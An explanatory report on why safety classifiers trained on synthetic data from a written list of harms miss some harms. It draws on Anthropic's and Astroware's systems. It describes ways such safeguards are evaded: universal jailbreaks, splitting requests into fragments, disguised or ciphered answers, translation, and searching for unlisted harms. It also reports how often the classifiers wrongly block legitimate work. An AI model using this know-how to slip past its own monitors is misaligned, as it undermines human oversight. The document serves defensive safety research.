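# Coverage gaps in safety classifiers trained on data generated from a written constitution

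## What is a constitution-trained safety classifier, and what is a coverage gap?

A safety classifier is a model that reads a user's input to a language model, the language model's output, or both, and scores how likely the text is to be harmful. Developers add it as a safeguard around the language model they want to protect (the guarded model), separate from any training that model has had to refuse requests. A constitution-trained classifier learns from synthetic examples that a language model writes based on a list of content categories to block and to allow. Anthropic, the AI developer that introduced the method in early 2025, calls this list a constitution, a term also used for a different kind of document that shapes a model's character. A coverage gap is a type of harmful content that the classifier fails to flag because its training data did not represent it.

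Two systems have enough public documentation to show the method in detail. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the one that Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from giving out information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a revised version. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI, describes a much broader classifier with openly released weights. Its constitution covers 29 areas of harm, from chemical weapons to copyright infringement, and its performance figures come from the company itself.

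### From a score to a block

An input classifier reads the prompt before the guarded model answers. An output classifier reads the answer, and can do so while the model is still generating it. In the 2025 system, the output classifier updates its score at every token (a word or piece of a word), using the text so far to estimate whether the complete answer will be harmful. The system stops the answer at the first token whose score passes a set limit. Cunningham and colleagues replaced both classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with its prompt. Astroware's classifier reads only prompts, so it can't catch a harmful answer to a prompt that looked harmless.

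The system blocks an exchange x when its score s(x) is greater than a threshold τ. Training determines the scores, and the developer then picks τ. A false negative is a harmful exchange that the system lets through, and a false positive is a harmless one that it blocks. Lowering τ reduces false negatives but increases false positives, and for a given classifier, no change to τ reduces both.

Anthropic's researchers limited false positives first, and the false-negative rate followed from that limit. Sharma and colleagues searched for the input and output thresholds that stopped the most jailbreaks (prompts built to get around a model's safeguards) while staying under several caps on wrongful refusals. On multi-turn queries from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, the classifiers could add no more than half a percentage point of false positives. Cunningham and colleagues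 set the thresholds for their main comparisons so that a classifier refused 0.1% of WildChat. A harm unlike anything in the training data may well get a middling score, which a strict cap would let through and a looser one would stop, so the size of a coverage gap depends in part on how many wrongful refusals the developer will accept.

A score above the threshold need not lead to a refusal. Astroware sets a separate threshold for each of its labels and leaves the response to the application, which might block the prompt, log it or send it to a human reviewer. In the final system of Cunningham and colleagues, a first stage that uses very little compute screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a stronger classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that the first stage can tolerate many more false alarms because its flags only escalate the exchange.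 In a month-long trial on live traffic, the first stage escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal.

### What the errors cost

False positives fall on ordinary users, especially those whose legitimate work is close to a forbidden subject. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., Anthropic, 2025) reports that the first prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which was too much to deploy. An improved version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, a difference that was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. But the improved version still wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, which sets graduate-level problems.

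Anthropic ran into this again in June 2026, when it launched Claude Fable 5 with broad biology classifiers that moved flagged requests to a less capable model. IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* reported that an immunologist had triggered them with standard cancer terminology. In August the company revised the classifiers and cut these diversions by about 85% in testing, but work such as virology and toxicology stayed off limits (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Anthropic said it had accepted tight restrictions at launch because misuse in a field like biology "could potentially be catastrophic" (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards*).

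How much a single false negative matters depends on the type of harm. For CBRN weapons, Sharma and colleagues argue that one leaked answer is seldom enough, because a novice needs reliable and detailed help with most steps of a long process. They therefore concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that each get past a model's safeguards on most questions in a domain. In their deliberately simple model of a 50-step process, the classifiers reduce the help a novice gets by about five orders of magnitude. The model assumes that each step succeeds or fails independently, which is less plausible when there is a coverage gap. If the training data omits a whole type of weapon, questions about its successive steps are likely to get past the classifier together, and the person asking may need no jailbreak at all.

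### Why developers start from a written list

Most moderation classifiers learn from examples that people have collected and labelled. Few such examples exist for catastrophic misuse, and gathering more would mean drawing dangerous text out of real users or paying people to write it. Synthetic generation is still hazardous because something has to write the harmful examples, usually a helpful-only model, which is trained to comply with requests but not to refuse harmful ones. But the developer controls the process and can generate as many examples as it wants. *HaloGuard 1.0* adds that collected datasets often reflect the labelling policy and phrasing of their source, which may not match the policy of the system that will use the classifier.

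A list is also relatively easy to change. Sharma and colleagues could adapt their classifiers to newly noticed weaknesses by editing the categories, generating new examples and retraining, without collecting data by hand. But NDTV Profit reported that Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the rules behind the biology classifier for Fable 5 before retraining and testing it.

The chemical-weapons constitution that Sharma and colleagues published is an example of the format. Its harmful part is less than a page long. It covers acquiring, producing, formulating and delivering Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly controlled class under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and ways of evading controls on chemical sales. The harmless part, which lists what the classifier must let through, is longer and includes household chemicals, school chemistry and the chemistry of cooking. Anthropic's example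 of the boundary is that recipes for mustard are allowed but recipes for mustard gas are not.

### Unwritten, unsampled and unlearned harms

A harmful exchange can get past such a classifier because of a failure in writing the constitution, generating the data, or training the classifier. An *unwritten harm* falls under no category in the constitution. An *unsampled harm* falls under a written category but resembles none of the generated examples. For instance, a category might cover a whole class of chemicals when the generating model wrote only about the famous ones. An *unlearned harm* resembles the generated examples, but the trained classifier still scores it below the threshold.

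Take all the harmful exchanges that reach a classifier. Let p(unwritten) be the share that fits no category, p(unsampled) the share that fits a category but looks like no example, and p(resembling) the share that looks like the examples; together they make up 1. Let m be the fraction that the classifier misses within each share. Then:

missed harm = p(unwritten) × m(unwritten) + p(unsampled) × m(unsampled) + p(resembling) × m(resembling)

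The last product is the unlearned harm. The training data did represent this harm, so it is a gap only in a loose sense, but it belongs in the total because a harmful exchange that the classifier passes does the same damage whatever the cause. A harm that nobody wrote down may still happen to look enough like a listed one to be flagged, so m(unwritten) can be well below 1.

The borders are less sharp than the formula suggests, because "resembles" is a matter of degree and a category can be as broad as its author chooses. Astroware's constitution has a catch-all category for general harm that could cover almost anything, so on paper it leaves almost no harm unwritten. But the generating model must still produce examples for that category, and *HaloGuard 1.0* warns that a coarse instruction tends to produce a few typical cases. Broad wording therefore moves a harm from unwritten to unsampled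 without making the classifier much more likely to flag it.

### Content, form and scope

Each of these failures can concern content, meaning the harm an exchange would enable, or form, meaning how someone words, encodes, translates or frames it. Astroware's constitution separates the two by giving each subcategory a set of variations in request style, level of detail and layout. Astroware's report uses "coverage gap" for a problem of form. In early tests, the classifier missed harmful prompts far more often in translation than in English. The weaknesses that Cunningham and colleagues found in the 2025 system were also problems of form. Attackers broke a request into scattered, harmless-looking fragments, or had the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless without the prompt. The constitution already covered the underlying request.

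Much of the published evidence on these classifiers concerns disguised requests for listed harms. In Anthropic's red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a safeguard fail so that its developers can repair it), participants tried to get answers to a fixed set of CBRN questions, ten in the first programme and eight in the later ones. They found no universal jailbreak in over 1,700 hours of work on the 2026 system. This is good evidence about how the system handles disguised requests for those harms, but little evidence about how it handles plain requests for harms that aren't listed.

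A missing category may also be deliberate. Sharma and colleagues note that they did not train their chemical-weapons classifiers to catch someone planning a bank robbery. Their harmless constitution even includes a section of harmful subjects unrelated to chemistry, such as phishing, counterfeiting and hacking a power grid, so the training data teaches the classifier to let them through. Other safeguards, such as the guarded model's own refusals, have to stop them. Astroware likewise excludes insults and hate speech that ask the model for nothing. These exclusions are not coverage gaps in the sense used here, because someone has considered the harm and can use another safeguard against it, which nobody can do for a harm they have overlooked.

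### A worked example

The following figures are invented. Suppose 1,000 harmful exchanges, all within the classifier's intended scope, reach the guarded model.

| Relation to the constitution and data | Exchanges | Flagged | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resembles the generated examples | 800 | 95% | 40 |
| Written category, unlike any example (unsampled) | 100 | 70% | 30 |
| No written category (unwritten) | 100 | 30% | 70 |
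| Total | 1,000 | 86% | 140 |

The classifier misses 14% of harmful exchanges, and half of those misses come from the tenth of exchanges that the constitution doesn't cover. A test built from the constitution would include only the 900 exchanges that the constitution covers, so it would show 70 misses, or 7.8%, even with unsampled cases in their true proportion. A test that reused the training data generator would show about 5%. If the classifier learned its existing training examples perfectly, 100 of the 140 misses would still remain.

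These averages also understate the risk from people who search for gaps. Someone who finds the region the constitution doesn't cover gets past the classifier seven times in ten, compared with one time in twenty for familiar cases. The table counts every miss equally, though a single miss could do more harm than all the others combined.

The 30% is the least certain number in the table. If what a classifier learns about listed harms carries over well enough for it to flag 90% of unlisted ones, total misses fall to 8%, and an incomplete constitution matters little. If nothing carries over, total misses rise to 17%. The miss rate on the test built from the constitution is 7.8% in both cases. In a real deployment, the share of harms that are unlisted is also unknown and hard to estimate. But the amount of carry-over determines how much the safeguard depends on its authors' foresight, so the question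 to pursue is whether a classifier can catch harms its authors did not think of.

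## How are training examples made from written harm categories?

What a constitution-trained classifier treats as harmful depends on the language model it was built from and the examples its developers generated for it. The constitution controls only the examples. Anthropic and Astroware both write a list of harm categories first and then have a language model turn the entries into prompts, but they divide up harm differently and record what they have covered in different ways.

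Sharma and colleagues (2025) trained two sets of classifiers. The first guarded the model in a public red-teaming programme on CBRN weapons. The second was trained later with an improved method and covers only chemical weapons. The constitution they published is for the second set. They withheld some details of the pipeline to protect the system.

### The chemical-weapons constitution

The harmful list has four headings for Schedule 1 chemicals: acquisition, production, formulation and delivery. Only delivery has subheadings, which run from storage to planning a release. The separate entry on evading controls covers export rules, suppliers' checks on orders, and information about access to chemical laboratories. It also applies to Schedule 2 chemicals.

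The list relies on the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees, rather than naming individual chemicals. Under the guidelines in OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*, reasons to put a chemical in Schedule 1 include that it has been developed, produced, stockpiled or used as a weapon, or that it poses a high risk, for instance because its structure closely resembles that of a chemical already on the schedule. The grounds for Schedule 2 include a significant risk from toxicity combined with other properties that could make a chemical usable as a weapon, according to Acts Online's reprint of the annex.

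Borrowing the treaty's definitions lets a very short rule cover many substances, including some its author might not have thought to name. It also passes the treaty's omissions on to the classifier. If the member states added a chemical to Schedule 1, the written rule would cover it at once, but the classifier would not change until Anthropic generated new examples and retrained it. Those examples would cover the chemical only if the generating model knew about the addition.

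The rule depends on the subject of the conversation and makes no exception for a good purpose, so it applies to a chemist with a legitimate interest in producing a Schedule 1 chemical as well as to an attacker.

### Writing the queries and answers

A helpful-only model first writes queries that span the categories in the constitution. It then writes harmful and harmless answers to each query to train the output classifier. Another language model removes any queries or answers in which the helpful-only model refused by accident. Sharma and colleagues call this filtering crucial, because accidental refusals and off-topic answers can make the classifier worse.

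The pipeline also labels the examples, so no person has to judge each one. These are hard labels, which mark an example as either harmful or harmless. In a 2026 experiment, Cunningham and colleagues replaced them with soft labels, which are graded scores from a classifier they had already trained. With these, they needed only about a quarter of the full dataset to train linear probes, very small classifiers that use the guarded model's internal activity as input. Soft labels can reflect uncertainty about borderline cases, but they add no new subject matter because the classifier that produces them was trained on the same kind of synthetic data.

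Anthropic's researchers also mix in pools of ordinary harmless inputs and outputs, which keep the classifier from flagging everyday use. They collected this material from outside contractors, not from customers' conversations. It is the main part of the training data that doesn't start from the constitution, and all of it is labeled harmless, so the harmful examples still come from the constitution's list of harm categories.

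### Changing how a request is worded

The next step makes altered copies of the examples while keeping their meaning. These alterations include translation, paraphrase, changes to the system prompt (the standing instructions that an application gives a model) and known styles of jailbreak, and the pipeline can apply several of them to one example. In the researchers' tests, adding more kinds of alteration generally made the classifiers more robust. But translating a question about production into French and putting it in a short story doesn't change its subject.

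Automated red-teaming disguises forbidden queries in more elaborate ways. A helpful-only model receives a forbidden query from the synthetic data and descriptions of known jailbreak techniques, then writes a new attack. It outlines the whole conversation before filling in each stage, so it can produce long attacks that span several turns. Other models judge whether the attack drew a harmful answer from the target system. Successful attacks go into a pool, and the attacking model uses them as examples in later attempts.

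Many attacks that seemed to succeed were poor training data because the answers had drifted from the original question, and training on them lowered performance. The researchers therefore kept an attack only if the answer it produced overlapped enough with a helpful-only model's answer to the plain query. They balanced the attacks with nearly as many harmless questions about dangerous subjects, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons.

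Attacks and harmless questions together usually made up less than 2% of the training samples. The chemical-weapons classifiers used neither, because in early experiments the supposedly harmless questions were too close to the forbidden categories and made the labels less reliable. Where Anthropic used the method, it took the forbidden queries from existing synthetic data, so the method could find new ways of asking about topics already in that data, but not new topics.

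The researchers trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up coded communication with the model, or to disguise an answer so that nobody can understand it without seeing the prompt. They instructed it to flag any attempt to teach the model a cipher, even if the hidden message is innocent. Because this rule depends on a request's form rather than its content, it can stop an encoded request for an unlisted harm without the classifier having to recognise the harm, but it doesn't cover the same request in plain language.

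### Training the input and output classifiers

Both classifiers are language models trained further on this data. The input classifier receives the user's text inside a written description of the task, which ends partway through a sentence about whether the text is harmful. The model's prediction of how the sentence continues is the verdict. This resembles the word prediction the model learned in its original training, which may be why it worked better than adding a separate scoring component.

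The output classifier has such a component anyway, because it makes it simple to score an answer while the guarded model is still writing it. Let an answer consist of T tokens, let y be 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and let p(k) be the classifier's estimate, after k tokens, that the complete answer is harmful. Training minimises this loss:

loss = λ × L_NTP + Σ L_BCE(y, p(k)), summed over k = 1, …, T

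L_BCE is binary cross-entropy, a standard penalty for wrong probabilities. It equals −log p(k) for a harmful answer and −log(1 − p(k)) for a harmless one, so a confident mistake adds far more to the loss than a hesitant one. L_NTP is the ordinary next-token prediction loss. It helps keep the model from fitting the classification task too narrowly, and λ sets its weight.

The sum runs over every position, but the label describes the complete answer. The first words of a harmful answer therefore count as harmful in training even when they are innocuous by themselves, and the classifier has to learn to predict whether an answer will become harmful. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes the successor to Astroware's prompt classifier. That system scores the guarded model's response, and its developers instead set where the harmful part begins when they generate the example.

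Anthropic's researchers also had to decide how to calculate p(k). If s(k) is the raw score at token k, the simplest choice is p(k) = s(k). Every token then contributes its own correction, which makes training stable. But a deployed classifier can't take back a decision to stop an answer, so a single high score matters even if the scores fall again straight afterwards. The highest score so far is a better match for that situation. The final method moves from one to the other:

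p(k) = (1 − ω) × s(k) + ω × max(s(1), …, s(k))

The weight ω starts at 0 and rises steadily to 1, which it reaches three-quarters of the way through training.

For illustration, suppose a harmless answer gets raw scores of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.3 on its first three tokens. With ω = 0, the penalty at the third token is −ln(0.7), or about 0.36. With ω = 1, the estimate stays at 0.8 and the penalty is −ln(0.2), or about 1.61. The brief spike now raises the penalty at every later position, so the classifier learns to give high scores only to harmful answers. Using the maximum from the start can make training unstable, because only the highest-scoring token receives a correction.

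Sharma and colleagues also got the best results when they started from a base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no further training in how to behave. A model already trained to be harmless did worse, probably because that training had biased it about what counts as harmful. For example, it might treat all talk of explosives as forbidden when the constitution forbids only some of it. Removing that bias makes the classifier follow the constitution's list of harms more closely. It may also remove some protection against harms that aren't on the list, since the bias could have raised their scores.

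### HaloGuard's constitution and generation grid

Astroware's constitution has 46 files, 29 on areas of harm and 17 on ordinary subjects such as cooking, programming and academic research. The files contain 490 categories and 2,940 subcategories. The pipeline generates examples from individual subcategories.

Only some of the 2,940 subcategories describe harms. The 17 ordinary files account for 524, and the other 2,416 include both harmful subcategories and the legitimate subjects next to them. If those 2,416 include exactly one harmless counterpart for each harmful subcategory, about 1,200 describe harms. This is still far more detailed than the 9 to 14 broad categories that *HaloGuard 1.0* attributes to earlier open classifiers.

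Each subcategory comes with a grid of variations on three axes. Interaction style can be a direct request, a role-play or a hypothetical question. Depth can be an overview, a step-by-step account or technical detail. Format can be prose, a list, or questions and answers. One option from each axis gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations. (The report's overview diagram mentions seven coverage axes, but the text defines only these three.)

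A risk tier determines how much of the grid the pipeline uses. It uses all 27 combinations for the most serious harmful subcategories, while for a sensitive but harmless one it might use only direct requests for an overview. Because the grid is explicit, Astroware can count the examples in each cell and generate more where there are too few.

### From an arson rule to a training pair

In the violence file, the arson category includes a subcategory for the use of accelerants, substances that help a fire spread. The entry briefly describes the prohibited behaviour and lists telltale words, including "flammable liquid" and "pour pattern". It also lists legitimate subjects that share this vocabulary: analysing fire investigation reports, detecting accelerants in forensic science, lighting campfires and teaching fire science.

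*HaloGuard 1.0* describes using this information to write a harmless counterpart, called a mirror. A mirror keeps the topic and as much of the vocabulary as possible but changes the purpose to one of nine legitimate kinds, including legal, historical, journalistic and forensic. It must cite four to six real references, such as statutes, court cases or agencies, and end with an instruction not to include operational detail. Astroware checked these references with a search tool and corrected errors in roughly 3% of them. The software that assembles the constitution treats a missing mirror as an error.

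The generating model then receives the rule together with a sample of real text that sets the length and tone. In a single call, it writes a harmful prompt and its harmless twin. An invented pair for the accelerant entry might look like this:

| | Harmful prompt | Harmless twin |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Help with choosing a flammable liquid to burn down a building | How investigators tell from a pour pattern that someone used a flammable liquid |
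| Style | Short, casual, direct | Short, casual, direct |
| Purpose | Committing arson | Investigating arson |
| Label | Unsafe, under the violence policy | Safe |

The two records share an identifier, and the pipeline keeps them together from then on. A classifier trained on harmful prompts and random harmless ones could get good results by simply reacting to the word "accelerant". On the paired records, that shortcut gives the wrong answer half the time. *HaloGuard 1.0* takes the idea from Kaushik and colleagues (2020), who edited documents just enough to reverse the correct label. Classifiers trained on the original documents failed on the edited ones, and vice versa.

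Astroware says every harmful subcategory has a harmless mirror. The violence file printed in its report, which it calls a pilot, has 17 harmful subcategories and 15 harmless ones, so that file alone doesn't show a one-to-one match. Many harmless entries in such files also serve a broader purpose. One covers violent figures of speech in business, such as a plan to "crush the competition".

A classifier that has learned to recognise harmful intent might apply that skill to subjects outside its training data, which is the best reason to expect pairs to help with unlisted harms. But the training gives no direct practice in this, because Astroware can write a mirror only for a harm that already has an entry.

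### Real phrasing, disguises and quality checks

Prompts that a language model writes freely tend to be too tidy and explicit, and a classifier can learn to recognise that style instead of the harm. Astroware counters this with style samples from existing collections of safety-related prompts, such as WildGuard, Aegis and ToxicChat. The sources it lists total about 161,000 records. Generated prompts also tend to be longer than requested, so the pipeline sets shorter target lengths and keeps very short prompts from being expanded.

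These collections could in principle have revealed harms missing from the constitution. Astroware uses them only for style samples and for harmless examples that are easy to mistake for harmful ones, and it doesn't let imported records change the constitution's boundaries. This avoids inheriting other datasets' labelling mistakes, but it also means that a real prompt about an unlisted harm may influence the style of the generated prompts without adding its subject to the list.

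The pipeline then disguises some of the examples with mechanical changes, such as encodings, unusual spacing and different file formats, and with more than 60 approved attack patterns, including role-play and false claims of authority. In the pool from which Astroware compiled the final dataset, 74,419 records had an attack pattern, 210,396 had a mechanical change and 25,558 had both. Harmless prompts get the same disguises as harmful ones, because the classifier could otherwise learn to treat every role-play as dangerous. The pipeline also translates the basic pairs into 46 languages, though coverage is thinner in some.

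Astroware applies six kinds of quality control to the data. It checks that each label fits the content and category, and that harmless examples don't contain usable instructions for causing harm. It removes refusals and empty or malformed prompts. A judge model compares the remaining records with the constitution and rewrites those that don't follow it, but skips batches containing encoded text because it can't decode them. Astroware also keeps a log of rejected and rewritten records and has another model explain why each label is correct. If that model can't justify a label, the record gets a warning flag.

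An early filter searched for refusals by looking for English phrases and missed one in Swahili, which then entered the data with a harmless label. Astroware now converts each translation into a numerical representation of its meaning, compares it with 16 typical refusals in several languages, and drops it if the match is too close.

These checks compare each record with the constitution, so they can remove a bad example of a listed harm but can't reveal that a harm is missing from the list. They can still expose some faults in the rules. In *HaloGuard 1.0*, when the examples meant to be harmless under a policy repeatedly contain dangerous instructions, Astroware takes this as a sign that the policy or its generation prompt is badly specified.

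### The finished dataset and its training loss

The released dataset has 1,259,451 records.

| Type of record | Records | Share | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 440,545 | 35.0% | Shows what to block |
| Harmless-boundary | 602,769 | 47.9% | Shows what to allow close to a particular harm |
| Shared-harmless | 216,137 | 17.2% | Represents ordinary use |

Nearly two-thirds of the records are harmless, and most of those closely resemble a listed harm. Much of the effort therefore goes into distinguishing listed harms from similar harmless content.

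There are about 470,000 English records, of which 45.4% are harmful. That is an average of roughly 180 harmful examples for each of an estimated 1,200 harmful subcategories, or six or seven for each combination in the grid if they were spread evenly. The real distribution is probably uneven, and these figures count disguised versions of the same request separately.

Astroware divides the records into training, evaluation and test sets by concept, so a harmful prompt, its twin, and all their disguises and translations go into the same set. Otherwise, the harmful prompt could be in the training set and its twin in the test set, and the classifier might get a misleadingly good score by recognising the topic. The test set still comes from the same constitution as the training data, however.

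The classifier itself is an openly available Qwen3.5 language model that Astroware trained to write out a label after reading a prompt. For a prompt x and a label made up of tokens y(1), …, y(n), the loss is:

loss = −Σ log p(y(i) | y(1), …, y(i−1), x), summed over i = 1, …, n

Training penalizes the model whenever it gives a low probability to the next token of the correct label. Three passes through the data on two H100 processors took eight hours for the version with 0.8 billion parameters and 31 hours for the version with 4 billion.

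Each of the 75 labels that Astroware's model can assign combines a verdict with a policy category, whereas Anthropic's output classifier produces only a probability of harm. Astroware's labels can therefore identify the policy behind a block. But to flag a harm that isn't listed, the model has to assign it to a listed policy or to the catch-all category for general harm.

### What each developer counts as covered

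Anthropic's published constitution lists broad classes of conversations, such as those about producing any Schedule 1 chemical. It divides delivery into five smaller parts, but each still applies to every Schedule 1 chemical. The helpful-only model largely determines which chemicals and steps appear in the examples. A broad class may therefore include a harm that the constitution's author never considered, as long as the model generates examples of it.

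Astroware counts coverage by subcategory and by cell in the grid. This guarantees some examples of each harm named in the constitution and shows where the data is thin. *HaloGuard 1.0* says that coverage can be only as complete as the constitution is detailed. A harm without a subcategory has no cell in the grid, so a dataset can fill every cell and still leave out an entire type of harm.

Anthropic and Astroware both write a constitution listing the harm categories before they generate any data. Most of the later steps produce variations of what the list already contains, by rewording a request, translating it, disguising it or pairing it with a similar harmless request. Astroware adds some handcrafted records for weaknesses that its subcategories don't cover, but the ones it describes concern personas, fictional settings and borderline cases, not new areas of harm. A harm missing from the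 list would enter the harmful examples only if the generating model wrote about it while producing an example of a listed harm, or if a person added it.

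## Where do harms drop out between the written rules and the trained classifier?

The constitution omits some harms. It includes others that are lost later because a language model writes examples of only their most familiar forms, a filter deletes the examples, or the examples are mislabeled as harmless.

### Writing the list

In a dataset of real conversations, a broad label such as "cyber abuse" covers whatever attacks users asked about, including some that the label's writers had never heard of. A synthetic dataset has no users to supply such examples, so *HaloGuard 1.0* ties the completeness of its data to the detail of its categories.

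More detail in the written rules helps the training data cover more of the harms those rules include, but only a new entry can cover a harm they omit. Astroware lists thinly filled categories, inconsistent boundaries and noisier labels as drawbacks of fine categories. It sets a target count for each subcategory and upsamples those with too few examples. If it does this by repeating existing examples, the counts even out but the data becomes no more varied.

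A harm can also be on the list and still fall outside the classifier's task. Astroware's constitution has separate files for hate speech and harassment, but its classifier only judges requests for harmful help, so an insult that requests nothing should score near zero. For this reason, *HaloGuard 1.0* gives no results for RTP-LX, a multilingual test of toxic language. Astroware plans to cover such speech in a later release, with new categories, training data and tests. Until then, a reader who sees only the list of policies could easily expect the classifier to catch every kind of hate speech.

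### Broad instructions and typical examples

Once a category exists, a language model has to fill it with examples, and it tends to return to the most typical ones. Suppose it produces a particular kind of harm with probability q each time it writes an example for the category. If the examples are independent, the chance that none of n examples contains that harm is:

P(absent) = (1 − q)^n

Suppose q is 1 in 10,000. After 1,000 examples, there is still a 90% chance that the harm has never appeared, and lowering that chance to 5% takes about 30,000 examples. A narrower instruction might raise q to 1 in 100, and then about 300 examples would be enough. This is the main argument for Astroware's 2,940 subcategories. But harmful subcategories average roughly 180 English examples each, so a one-in-100 case would still be missing about 16% of the time. Even when the case does appear, a single example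 among hundreds of thousands of records may teach the classifier very little.

Astroware's grid of variations probably doesn't help much here, because it only multiplies the versions of whatever harm the model chose to write about.

Synthetic training data can vary in ways that don't help a classifier. Zhang, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains*, trained classifiers to recognise injuries from 362 photographs of simulated disaster casualties. They used several image generators to expand the training set to 2,000 images per class. One was a general-purpose OpenAI model, which they gave 2,000 different prompts that varied the person's age, gender and background. Its images looked realistic but were very similar to one another, and cleaner than the photographs, which had bad lighting, awkward angles and dirt over the wounds.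 Across five tasks, no generator consistently beat the standard method of randomly altering the existing photographs.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the generated images mostly reinforced what the classifiers could already do. Their validation set was small, and the finding is only an analogy here because it concerns images of injuries, not text about weapons. They also cite earlier work in which synthetic images did help, either because real examples were plentiful or because the researchers controlled the relevant variation. The second case supports Astroware's approach of specifying the variation in advance, if someone knows which variation matters.

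### Prompts that are too clean

Generated prompts also tend to be clean and explicit, whereas real users write fragments, leave out their reasons and rely on what they said earlier. *HaloGuard 1.0* warns that overly clean data inflates apparent accuracy. A test set from the same generator won't reveal the problem, because its prompts are equally clean.

Astroware addresses part of this by borrowing the style of real prompts. The problem recurred in translation, where models turned short, slangy requests into polished, formal sentences. Astroware now has the translating model identify the original's register, tone and voice before translating, and tells it not to complete or improve the text.

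Training inputs can also be much shorter than real ones. Astroware trains on inputs of up to 1,200 tokens, while inputs averaged about 19,300 tokens in the 1,000 Claude.ai exchanges that Sharma and colleagues sampled to estimate computing costs. For long inputs, Astroware proposes running the classifier on overlapping sections and flagging the whole input if any section looks harmful. This can find a harmful request inside a long document, but a harm that depends on combining distant parts could look innocent in every section. The method is also slow, so Astroware intends it mainly for checks that run separately from the live conversation.

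### Self-harm queries with more context

If typical, explicit queries are the easy ones, safeguards should do worse on queries with more context. Rashid, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *NodeSyn* with a method for generating evaluation queries. They fine-tuned a language model on 2,576 expert-written entries to divide a broad subject into three levels of increasingly specific topics. Another model searched for published sources on those topics and extracted details such as the country and the social groups affected. Each query combined a topic, these details, a type of user and a purpose.

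Four mainstream language models then answered these queries, along with queries from people and queries that a language model had written from a generic instruction. Another language model rated the answers. On medical advice, an average of 6.5% of answers to the generic queries lacked a disclaimer, compared with 23.6% for the human queries and 29.8% for NodeSyn's.

For self-harm, the researchers also ran three safety classifiers, which they call guard models and don't name. The table compares the share of answers that the rating model labeled unsafe, averaged across the four language models, with the share of query-answer pairs that each guard model flagged.

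| Source of self-harm queries | Rated unsafe | Flagged by guard A | Flagged by guard B | Flagged by guard C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 7.9% | 0.07% | 2.08% | 0.60% |
| Generic generation | 5.1% | 0.19% | 4.16% | 0.56% |
| NodeSyn, all three levels | 16.5% | 0.56% | 4.21% | 1.44% |

Guard B flagged almost the same share of query-answer pairs for the generic and NodeSyn queries, although the rating model found about three times as many unsafe answers to the NodeSyn queries as to the generic ones. When the guard models were given only the queries, they classified NodeSyn queries as safe more often than generic or human ones. Guard B passed 56.35% of the NodeSyn queries and 13.69% of the human queries.

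These figures don't mean that guard B missed 56% of harmful requests. A query with no stated intent to self-harm may be reasonable to pass, and the human-written set came from work on detecting suicidal thoughts in forum posts, so its examples may be easier to recognise. The rating model could also mark an answer as risky for giving no details of where to find help, while a typical guard model looks for harmful content. The rating model was the only rater, and human reviewers found mistakes in 60 of the 700 cases they checked.

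A comparison within NodeSyn is cleaner because only the level of detail changes. With two levels of topics, the average failure rate was 24.86% on medical advice and 13.76% on self-harm. Adding a third level raised these to 29.78% and 16.47%. Both increases are statistically significant but fairly small, so more detailed categories uncover more failures, but most appear without the added detail.

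Rashid and colleagues tested safeguards but didn't train any, so applying their results to training data is an inference. If the model that generates data from a constitution writes the way their generic generator did, the classifier will be trained mostly on easy cases. Their study also includes an example of an unwritten harm, because the guard models had no category suited to medical advice. The researchers therefore left that subject out of the guard-model test.

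### Refusals and filters

Anthropic writes its harmful examples with a helpful-only model. Astroware translates its examples with general-purpose models, including versions of Qwen and Grok, which sometimes refuse. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that refusals typically remove 5% to 20% of the harmful records in a language, and more in low-resource languages. Deleting a refusal keeps a mislabelled record out of the data, but the harmful request is then missing from that language's examples.

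The loss could be much larger among the most serious examples than it is overall. Suppose a translator receives 1,000 harmful prompts, of which 100 are severe, and refuses 5% of the ordinary ones and 60% of the severe ones. It refuses 105 prompts, or 10.5%, which is within Astroware's range. But only 40 severe prompts remain, and their share of the data falls from 10% to 4.5%. Astroware's figures don't show whether refusals follow this pattern, but it is plausible because developers generally train models to refuse the most dangerous requests most reliably.

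A model may also agree to translate a harmful request but soften it, leaving a mild sentence with a harmful label. To catch this, Astroware uses a second model to compare each harmful translation with the English original and reject any that are vaguer or tamer. In a trial with Amharic, this checker rejected 29 of 30 translations that Astroware's other checks and a manual review had found accurate. Leaving it on would have removed almost all of the harmful Amharic data, so Astroware switched it off for Amharic, Hausa, Yoruba and similar cases, where softened translations can now get through.

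One provider's Yoruba translations often collapsed into repeated words, so Astroware drops a translation of eight or more words if fewer than 40% of its words are distinct or if any pair of words occurs four or more times.

Astroware also limits translated data. Without a limit, harmless translations made up so much of the data that the classifier got worse at catching harmful English prompts. Each language other than English can now contribute at most eight records from any one subcategory. This protects performance in English but leaves very little room for unusual versions of a harm in any other language.

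### When thin coverage blocks too much

The effect on other languages is harder to predict than a simple rise in missed harm. Astroware tested its classifiers on PolyGuardPrompts, a benchmark with about 29,000 prompt-output pairs in 17 languages, using only the prompt labels. Its 0.8-billion-parameter version scored 86.1 on F1, which combines the share of harmful prompts a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct. Three classifiers from the benchmark's own developers scored between 83.8 and 87.1. But Astroware's score is an average, and its results differ greatly between groups of languages.

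| Language group | Harmful share of the group's data | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 45.4% | 22.1% | 0.3% |
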